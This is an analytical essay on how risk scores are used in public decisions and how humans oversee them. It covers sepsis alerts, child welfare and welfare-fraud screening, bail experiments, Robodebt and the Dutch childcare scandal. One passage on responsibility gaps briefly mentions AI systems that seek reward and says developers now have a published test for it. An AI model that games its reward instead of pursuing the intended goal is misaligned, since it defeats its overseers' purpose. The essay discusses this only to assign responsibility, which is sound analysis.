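Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUC, the chance that a patient who develops sepsis scores higher than one who doesn't. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5. In outside tests, the first version's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

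Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the target and inputs were partly to blame. Epic had tested the first version against a non-clinical definition of sepsis, and its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors often give because they already suspect an infection. The second version, released in 2022, uses a published clinical definition, Sepsis-3, as its target and is trained on data from each hospital's own patients (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*).

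Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 visits to four health systems. The new version triggered the real alarms while the old one ran silently in the background. The new one did better everywhere, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues found the threshold at which the new version caught 60% of cases in each:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
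|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis correctly left alone | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases or raise far more false alarms than it expected. The hospitals treat different patients, and each uses a locally trained version of the model, so a score of 30 may not mean the same risk at two hospitals. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, 0.92, yet four out of five flagged patients there did not develop sepsis, because so few of its patients had it.

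The 60% was a common standard for the comparison and did not come from weighing misses against false alarms. At that level, the alarms are worthwhile at Michigan only if a miss is at least 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm, and at Oregon only if it is at least 2.8 times as bad. Doctors might well accept both ratios for a deadly illness, but the number of alarms is also a problem. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. If staff responded to every score above the threshold, they would have to check between 24 and 69 scores to find one patient who developed sepsis within four hours. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alarms, and simulated a pause of eight hours. Such a pause also changes the decision rule, because it carries some risk that staff ignore a patient who is getting worse.

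These figures leave out patients who met the definition within their first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. If they count as misses, the alarm at Michigan caught about 42% of cases instead of 60%.

By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first. A better target had been available for almost three years, so publishing an improvement is not enough to end use of the older model.

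### Child welfare screening in Allegheny County

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using a risk score to help staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. State law requires them to investigate reports of abuse and severe neglect. Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) describes how the county's human services department and a team of outside researchers built the first version. Maltreatment is hard to establish, and deaths are too rare to train a model on, so the researchers trained the model to predict two events that the county records: a child's placement in foster care within two years and a further report about the child. Each child received a score from 1 to 20.

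The county set a threshold above which staff must investigate unless a supervisor overrules the score. Its leaders cared most about children who had died or nearly died from maltreatment, so it chose the threshold to include as many of them as possible. The threshold covered 24% of reports and 49% of these children, about twice the share that random selection would have covered, but about half the children were still below it. The death or injury happened more than 50 days after a report in only 18 cases, so few could have been preventable. The county instead used the deaths and near-deaths as a sign of high-risk families.

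This reasoning covers only misses. A county that cared only about misses would investigate every report, so something else must have kept the share investigated to 24%. Of the children above the threshold, 22% entered foster care within two years. If those are the cases worth finding, the policy makes sense when a miss is at least 3.5 times as bad as a needless investigation, and a public debate could start from a number like that.

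The threshold sets a default that staff can override. They followed it in 61% of cases between December 2016 and November 2018, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

The county later changed the rule several times. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union, examined a version that called for an investigation if anyone in the household scored 18 or more and at least one child was under 16. Under this version, if a report concerned a 5-year-old with a score of 5, whose siblings scored 10 and 18, the whole family would count as high risk. Using the highest score works like lowering the threshold for larger families. If each child had a 15% chance of scoring 18 or more and siblings' scores were independent, a family with three children would have a 39% chance of at least one child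 scoring that high. Siblings' scores are related, so the real effect is smaller.

Under this rule, 33% of households with a Black member counted as high risk, compared with 20% of other households, and household size did not explain the gap. The ACLU also removed data on juvenile probation, which disproportionately affects Black families. This lowered the AUC only from 0.739 to 0.737, so the county could have left these data out with almost no loss of accuracy.

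Other studies found that racial gaps in the county's decisions shrank after it introduced the tool. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) summarises a Stanford evaluation that compared about 31,000 children before the change with about 20,000 after it. Staff investigated slightly more reports overall and shifted towards higher-risk children. The gap in investigation rates between Black and White children fell by 32%, but this fall was not statistically significant, and the later period included the pandemic. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) also found that gaps shrank, including a 46% fall in the gap for investigations. The county calls that study independent, but two of its three authors belonged to the team that built the tool.

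These findings are compatible with the ACLU's, because the score can flag Black households more often while staff who use it treat families less unequally than staff did before. The comparison with earlier decisions matters more for deciding whether to abolish the tool, and the ACLU's tests of alternative rules are more useful for deciding how to improve it.

In October 2026, Allegheny County DHS's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still described the tool as in use. According to the page, the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", but according to the ACLU, it estimates the chance that the county will remove the child from home. Removal is the county's own decision and usually follows an investigation, so the score can help cause the outcome it predicts. When the county checked the first version against hospital records, children with the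 highest score were 17 times as likely as those with the lowest to have been treated for an assault. That supports using removal as a rough proxy for harm, but it doesn't justify describing the two as the same.

### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam tried to avoid the mistakes of earlier Dutch systems that had wrongly accused people of fraud. Its Smart Check model scored welfare applications on 15 characteristics, excluding gender, nationality and age, and sent those scoring above 0.56 to investigators. City staff wanted to run fewer investigations and find problems in a larger share of them. They used the label "investigation worthy" as the target. The labels came from about 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that the term was open to interpretation.

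Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained the model and had the city run tests on its data. The results for the original model show how much the verdict on fairness depends on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 35% | 53% |
| Share of all applicants flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |
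| Chance of a flag for someone who had done nothing wrong | 26% | 44% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on three measures and against Dutch applicants on the other. The figures imply that 60% of non-Dutch and 47% of Dutch applicants in these data were labelled "investigation worthy". When these shares differ, an imperfect model can't be equal on every measure. The difference may itself reflect biased labels. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. It reweighted past cases until the gap by nationality almost disappeared.

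In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. The model flagged more people than caseworkers did but was no better at finding problems. It also now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often than others. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low.

A change in population can explain why. More than half of the training cases had the label "investigation worthy", but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose the scores were accurate probabilities for a group in which half the cases deserved investigation, and that such cases look alike in both groups. A score of 0.56 then means odds of 0.56/0.44 = 1.27. In a population where 7% of cases deserve investigation, the odds are lower by a factor of 0.07/0.93:

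1.27 × 0.075 = 0.096, or a probability of about 9%

Taken at face value, a threshold of 0.56 implies that a needless investigation is slightly worse than a miss. In the new population, the same threshold implies that a miss is about ten times as bad as a needless investigation. The city would have had to raise the threshold to about 0.94 to keep the original balance. This calculation is rough because nobody knows the true share, but it shows that an unchanged threshold can come to imply the opposite judgement. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but it would not by itself have explained or removed the new bias.

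Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes who took part in these choices. An advisory council that included welfare recipients persuaded the city to drop some variables, then in March 2022 called for the project to end. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Elected city councillors learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start. The official responsible for social affairs stopped it in November 2023.

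The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use. It still includes the claim that the model judges applications better than staff do, which the pilot did not confirm. The city has gone back to caseworkers, who, according to its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Caseworkers also have to decide how suspicious an application must look before they send it to investigators, but their threshold isn't written down, which makes it harder for outsiders to check.

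## What experiments show about people overseeing algorithms

Allegheny County relies on its staff to notice and override wrong risk scores. This is case review, in which a person looks at an algorithm's output for one case and decides whether to follow it. The other form of human oversight is rule review, in which people set or revise what applies to every case, such as the target, the threshold or the weight given to each kind of error. Researchers have tested case review far more than rule review.

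### Automation bias and selective overriding

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system even when available information shows that it is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, from commission errors, in which a person acts on a false flag. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) recounts flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made such errors about 55% of the time, although they could have checked the information they needed.

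The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to ignore a useful algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, where people can in principle know the right answer, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of human behaviour, where even the best algorithm is often wrong.

Reviewers may also override some recommendations more readily than others. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) describes a risk tool in Kentucky that recommended immediate release without bail for 90% of defendants. The share judges released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, then fell back. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study that found Kentucky judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for White ones.

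Selective overriding can make a person and an algorithm together less accurate than the algorithm alone. Suppose an algorithm is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a reviewer overrides half of its 20 mistakes and 15% of its 80 correct answers. The reviewer fixes 10 cases and spoils 12, so accuracy falls to 78%, even though the reviewer is more than three times as likely to override a mistake as a correct answer. If *a* is the algorithm's accuracy, *w* the share of mistakes that the reviewer overrides and *c* the share of correct answers, accuracy changes by:

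(1 − *a*) × *w* − *a* × *c*

Review therefore improves accuracy only if *w*/*c* exceeds *a*/(1 − *a*), which is 4 for an algorithm that is right 80% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. If misses are worse than false alarms, a reviewer who mainly corrects misses can improve outcomes overall even while lowering accuracy.

### Laboratory tests of case review

Green and Chen recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated the chance that each would miss a court date or be rearrested before trial. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw a risk score. Participants earned 1 − (estimate − outcome)² points for each estimate, where the outcome is 1 if the defendant missed a court date or was rearrested and 0 otherwise. A false alarm is an estimate above 50% for a defendant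 who did neither.

| | People alone | People who saw the score | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average points | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| False alarm rate | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

Seeing the score improved people's estimates, but 64% of those who saw it still did worse than the score alone, and 24% did better. More confident participants performed worse on average. When the score was higher than people's usual estimate for a defendant, participants moved 68% of the way towards it for Black defendants and 54% for White ones.

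Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, then tested whether a better presentation would help. This time 1,156 people assessed defendants and 732 assessed loan applicants, with 40 cases each. The average points for some of the conditions were:

| Condition | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Score shown | 0.774 | 0.802 |
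| Score shown, then the true outcome after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Own estimate first, then the score and a second estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Score alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Asking people for their own estimate first worked best and also greatly reduced the racial differences in how they used the score. Explaining the score did not significantly improve their estimates. Revealing outcomes made their estimates worse, apparently because they began to answer 0% or 100% after seeing that each defendant either did or did not break the rules. Participants could not reliably judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's in any condition.

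These experiments gave people little chance to add to the algorithm's predictions. The defendant profiles included only race and gender beyond the information the algorithm had used, and the loan profiles included nothing beyond it. The score was also a weak predictor. In the second experiment, 32.3% of the sampled defendants broke the rules, so someone who answered 30% for every defendant would have earned about 0.78 points, as many as people in the best condition. Much of the score's benefit may have come from participants learning the average risk.

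Another explanation for poor case review, from Himmelreich's *Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), is that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones and so ignore advice when it would help them most. Himmelreich concludes that decision makers should commit in advance to following the algorithm. That would have raised accuracy in Green and Chen's experiments, but it is good advice only where the algorithm is better than the people.

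### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, Wisconsin, court commissioners decide at a first hearing whether arrested people can leave on a signed promise or must deposit cash bail. A trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 tested case review in these real decisions by giving commissioners the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in a randomly chosen half of the hearings. The PSA scores the risk of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime, and a formula turns these scores into a recommendation.

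In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the interim data. Commissioners' decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of cases when they didn't see it and 75.5% when they did. They required cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way, while the formula recommended it in 36%. The advice therefore had more effect on which defendants had to post cash bail than on how many did.

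*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, which show the same pattern. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, providing the PSA reduced release on a signed promise from 58% to 45%. Yet new criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly either.

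Griffin and colleagues suggest two likely reasons. The PSA distinguished poorly between high and low risks in the county, and bail affected the behaviour of only about 5% of arrested people. If the second reason is right, even a perfectly accurate score used without error would have changed outcomes very little, so these results alone are weak evidence against case review.

A better test is whether the advice made decisions more accurate, but that is hard to measure. When commissioners require bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done if released on a promise instead. Ben-Michael and colleagues address this by comparing the two random halves. Suppose each half has 1,000 people, of whom 750 would commit no crime if released on a promise. Nobody knows this number, but random assignment makes it roughly equal in both halves. If commissioners release 600 of these people without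 the score and 580 with it, the score has caused 20 more unnecessary bail decisions. Researchers can count the 600 and the 580 because they can see who was released and committed no crime.

Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), in the journal version of the paper, found no significant change in errors when commissioners saw the recommendation. Following the formula automatically would have caused more unnecessary bail. Commissioners alone did better than the formula if an unnecessary bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. The results were inconclusive at lower ratios and didn't show the formula to be better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. A large language model also did worse than the commissioners, but it dates from 2024 or earlier, and current models might do better.

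Dyevre (2026) reviews the research in *Man and Machine* and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### When staff caught wrong scores

Reviewers did better in Allegheny County. After the county introduced its child welfare score, a software fault set some of the inputs to zero, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. This created a natural experiment that also tests case review. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated what the scores should have been. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the score was introduced, and excluded reports that the law required staff to investigate.

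Staff used the score. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but among reports that belonged above the county's threshold, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. They did not rely on the score alone, however. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the others. The results supported their choices, since the county went on to provide services in more than half of the investigated cases in the first group, compared with 15% in the second.

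Staff were worse at catching scores that were too high. When the system mistakenly displayed a report as above the threshold, they overrode it 43% of the time by not investigating. That was not much more than the 34% they overrode among all reports displayed as above the threshold.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think several conditions helped. Staff could hear the call and look up the original records, and they had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. The system also didn't explain its score, and an explanation might have discouraged them from checking the records.

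| | Green and Chen's laboratory | Dane County | Allegheny County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Online workers | Court commissioners | Trained call screeners |
| Information beyond the score's inputs | Race and gender, or none | The hearing | The call and correct records |
| Result | Score improved people's accuracy, but score alone did better | Score brought no clear gain in accuracy, and score alone caused more false alarms | Staff caught many scores that were too low |

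The most plausible explanation for the difference is that reviewers need information the algorithm lacks and the skill to use it. No experiment has varied this across all three settings, so other factors, such as training or the quality of the score, may matter as much. The Allegheny study is good evidence that staff can catch faulty inputs, but because it treats the correctly calculated score as the right one, it does not test whether they would notice if the score predicted the wrong thing.

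### Changing the rule

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2018 that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that people in such studies knowingly gave up some accuracy to gain control over the output. Letting staff adjust a score may help an organisation persuade them to use it, but adjusting an output is closer to reviewing a case than to setting a threshold for everyone. People's willingness to use an algorithm also doesn't show that they would choose a good threshold for it.

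In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) asked 2,140 online participants to make simulated decisions about pretrial detention and government home-improvement loans. Participants still reviewed individual cases, but the experiment comes closer to the question of thresholds because it separated people's predictions from how they acted on them.

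Suppose a participant detains anyone whose risk seems to be above 50%. If a score raises their estimate of one defendant's risk from 40% to 60%, they detain that defendant because their prediction has changed. If they still estimate the risk at 45% after seeing the score but detain the defendant anyway, their threshold has fallen. Green and Chen therefore compared decisions at the same level of perceived risk.

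The score improved people's predictions but also changed how they weighed risk. In the loan task, participants became more cautious at every level of perceived risk, which reduced government aid by 8.3%. In the detention task, they reacted more strongly to increases in risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. A lower threshold gives misses more weight, so a government that introduces a score only to improve predictions could unintentionally change its objective.

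People could have revised the Dane County formula itself. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis of the trial by Kosuke Imai and coauthors, suggests that the formula's recommendations may be too severe unless a county considers missed court dates and new crimes serious enough. Revising the formula would affect every later recommendation, whereas a commissioner who rejects a harsh one helps only the person in that case.

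None of these experiments asked officials, doctors or the public to set the threshold or the costs of errors. A direct test could give several groups of officials the same score and ask each group to choose a threshold. Half of the groups would also see how many false alarms and misses each choice would cause. Researchers could compare the cost ratios implied by the groups' choices and ask whether members still accept those ratios after reading some of the cases. Without such tests, evidence on rule review comes mostly from organisations' records, such as the records of the experts who revised the rewards for ACAS X.

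### Time, workload and liability

Short experiments can miss changes that take months to appear. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) studied a Texas county that introduced risk scores overnight. Release without a cash payment rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither effect lasted more than two months.

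Using an algorithm can also change people's own skills. In Green and Chen's second experiment, people who made their own estimate before seeing each score earned 0.772 points for those first estimates, compared with 0.750 for people who never saw a score. They had apparently learned from the scores in earlier cases. Commissioners in Dane County saw the PSA in only half of their hearings, but anything they learned from it could also have influenced the other half, in which case the trial would underestimate the effect of using the PSA.

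*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) addresses carry-over between cases and distinguishes trials that randomise single decisions from those that randomise decision makers or whole groups of them. Randomising whole offices for several years would reduce the carry-over, but it would require many offices. It could also show whether new staff who have always worked with a score can still catch its mistakes, which the evidence from experienced screeners in Allegheny County can't show.

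Workload also differs between experiments and practice. Participants in Green and Chen's first experiment took an average of 20 minutes to complete 25 cases and two short surveys. Ben Green has pointed out that people who oversee algorithms often have many cases to review on a tight schedule (University of Michigan's Ford School, 2025). De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that time pressure and complex tasks may make people rely too much on an algorithm.

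Online participants also risk only a small bonus, while an official may face blame or a lawsuit. Suppose every wrong decision does 10 units of harm to the public, and an official who wrongly overrides the algorithm also suffers 10 units of blame. If *q* is the chance that the algorithm is wrong, overriding is better for the public when *q* is above one half. An official who counts both the harm and the blame expects a loss of 10*q* from following the algorithm and 20 × (1 − *q*) from overriding it, and so overrides only when *q* is above two thirds. Blame for following bad advice would make the official more willing to override. Experiments have found that making people accountable can reduce automation bias, so it probably matters which mistakes an organisation holds them responsible for.

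### Green's critique and the replies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green argues that such policies rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If they can't, requiring a reviewer gives false reassurance and lets agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for a bad algorithm. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), Spatola reports that human review is nevertheless becoming the default safeguard in American policy.

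Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and provide evidence that any planned human review works. The public could then examine and approve the plan through a democratic process. This is mainly rule review, since it concerns whether and how an agency uses an algorithm.

The Allegheny findings are the strongest evidence against the claim that people can't review cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that organisations should let reviewers contradict an algorithm and help them spot its errors. But one success under favourable conditions doesn't show that review will work elsewhere. Green's proposal could accommodate both results, because an agency with evidence like Allegheny's could keep its reviewers. Himmelreich shares Green's doubts about reviewers but would have them defer to the algorithm, which makes it even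 more important that someone has checked the algorithm's rule.

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) accepts that human oversight is unreliable but thinks researchers focus too narrowly on one person and one machine. Banks argues that the ability to oversee an algorithm depends on professionals' relationships with one another, with its developers, and with the people their decisions affect. A score that appears certain or a flattering chatbot may discourage professionals from asking colleagues for advice, and so weaken the expertise they need. Developers and professionals can also work together to correct data and monitor models, which would bring the two forms of oversight closer together.

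This account fits one detail of the Allegheny case, where staff needed a supervisor's agreement to override a high score. But the study didn't test whether the supervisors helped, and the requirement may have made staff less willing to override scores that were too high. Researchers could test Banks's idea by randomly assigning some reviewers to discuss difficult cases with colleagues before deciding.

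Green's demand for evidence before adoption is also hard to meet in practice. Dane County did better than most by agreeing to a randomised trial, but it did not wait for the results. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that the county would provide the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 3, 2020. The final report, which found no improvement in outcomes, came out four years later.

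## What inquiries, court cases and laws show about who answers for the objective

Dane County tested its bail scores in an experiment, but governments often look closely at an algorithm only after it has done harm. An official inquiry can demand documents and question the people involved, so it can establish what an audit or experiment can't: who chose the objective, who turned it into a rule and who knew about the problems. Australia and the Netherlands have held inquiries into benefits systems that wrongly demanded money from large numbers of people.

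### Robodebt's averaging rule

Robodebt was an Australian scheme, launched in 2015, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. A person's benefit depended on their income in each fortnight, but the scheme checked it against their income for a whole tax year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. Take the person's employment income for the year from tax records.
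2. Divide it evenly among the year's fortnights.
3. Compare this average with the income the person reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average is higher, ask the person for evidence that they did not under-report.
5. If they don't provide it, demand repayment.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The scheme averages the year's A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, which gives an income of A$1,000 in each. If the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the person's calculated entitlement is only A$50. The person owes nothing but receives a demand for A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$5,850 in total.

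Averaging works for people with steady incomes, but many recipients' incomes varied a lot from one fortnight to the next. The fifth step made the problem worse because it treated a failure to send evidence as proof of a debt. Suppose 30% of those who sent no evidence had really been overpaid. Sending all of them a demand then makes sense only if missing a real debt is at least 2.3 times as bad as pursuing a false one. A minister could have debated that ratio in public, but the scheme's rules did not require anyone to work it out.

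### Who approved Robodebt and who could have stopped it

The objective was to save money, with a target of A$1.7 billion, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Officials at the Department of Human Services developed the averaging proposal in late 2014 and early 2015. The Department of Social Services advised that using averages to determine entitlement was unlawful. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, authorised further work, and in March a cabinet committee approved the scheme as part of a budget proposal, one of 51 from the same portfolio. The document before the committee contained no mention of the averaging or the legal problem.

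Other people had chances to stop the scheme once it was running. Tribunals ruled against averaging in numerous individual cases, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes, but the government carried on. The welfare researcher Peter Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. In April of that year, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The government did not stop raising debts from averages alone until November 2019, after the Solicitor-General had advised that parts of the process did not comply with the law.

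By then, the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Mothers told the later inquiry about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The government cancelled the debts and settled a class action in 2020. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) puts the cost to the state at A$565 million. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

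The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It made 57 recommendations and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In 2026 the anti-corruption commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell of Human Services intentionally misled Social Services officials preparing the cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson of Social Services intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including former prime minister Scott Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

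Both findings concern people who misled a body that could have stopped the scheme. Nobody was found corrupt for choosing a bad rule, and corruption law would be a poor tool for that, since officials can choose a bad rule in good faith. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thinks reforms to the budget process and to dealings with the Ombudsman should be enough to prevent the same kind of misconduct. Preventing another bad rule is harder, and Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, argues that Australia's reforms protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes of such harm.

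### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays childcare benefits in advance and checks them later. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score the risk that an application was wrong, and staff examined the highest-scoring applications. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that staff received no explanation of why an application had scored highly.

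The risk score influenced which parents staff checked, but a separate rule determined how much those parents had to repay. The administration read a 2005 law as requiring parents to repay the whole benefit if they could not account for even a small part of their childcare costs. A parent who received €10,000 and could not prove a payment of €200 might have to repay the full €10,000. Someone who tested the risk model alone would have seen a false alarm as a needless check, but for some families that check led to a debt they could not pay. The administration also stopped benefits for whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, without first establishing what each parent had done.

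In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of more than 200 families in one such group. That year, a legal adviser inside the administration wrote that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but managers did not follow the advice. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

A parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, parliament, the tax administration and the administrative courts. The government resigned in January 2021. Tens of thousands of parents had suffered, many from debts that lasted for years. The state promised each recognised victim at least €30,000. The data protection authority also fined the tax administration €2.75 million, but that money stayed within the state.

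| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the objective? | Ministers who wanted savings | Ministers and members of parliament who wanted less fraud |
| Who set the rule? | Officials at Human Services | Parliament through the 2005 law, and the tax officials who interpreted it and built the risk model |
| Who could have stopped it? | Both departments, the ministers and, with full information, the cabinet and the Ombudsman | Tax managers, ministers, parliament and the Council of State |
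| Who paid? | Benefit recipients, then taxpayers | Parents and their children, then taxpayers |

The Dutch case shows the risk of relying on case review alone. Staff reviewed the high-scoring applications, but they could not see the reasons for a score or change the repayment rule they worked under. More disclosure would probably have helped more in Australia than in the Netherlands, because Australian officials hid averaging from the cabinet, whereas Dutch judges knew about the all-or-nothing rule and upheld it for years.

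### The responsibility gap and the problem of many hands

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they can control it and predict roughly what it will do. If a machine changes its own rules as it learns, its maker and its operator may lose that control, and then it would be unfair to blame either.

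The usual reply is that designers and the organisations that deploy a system still make foreseeable choices about the target, the training data, the threshold and whether to use the system at all. The philosopher Deborah Johnson added in 2015 that people can avoid a responsibility gap, because whether one arises depends on how they arrange their duties. The American health score supports this reply. Nobody could have predicted every patient's score, but the manufacturer chose to predict costs, and comparing the scores with health records would have revealed the bias.

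Matthias's argument is stronger when developers have no reason to look for a fault. A developer could hardly have been expected to test for reward-seeking before anyone had studied it, but researchers have since published a test, so a developer who never looks for the problem now has a weaker excuse. As research makes more faults foreseeable, developers should answer for more of them.

Robodebt had no responsibility gap of this kind, because averaging was a fixed formula and an official with a calculator could have found the error. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described a different obstacle in 1996, the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a computer system, each may have done or known too little to seem responsible for the result. The cabinet committee that approved Robodebt's savings did not know about averaging, and the staff who administered the scheme had not designed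 it. Nissenbaum still thought people should be held responsible. She wanted clear standards of care, and strict liability for producers of consumer software, who would have to compensate people for harm even if they had been careful.

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled a "moral crumple zone". The operator protects the system by absorbing blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with confusing information. Much of the blame went to the pilots, although years of automation had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

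These accounts are compatible if people answer for what they could have changed. A call screener who ignores an obvious error in a score is responsible for that case, but not for the threshold's effects on every family in the county, because someone else chose the threshold. If an organisation records who made that choice and why, the problem of many hands becomes easier to solve.

### GDPR Article 22 and the Uber fine

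Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are made "solely" by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

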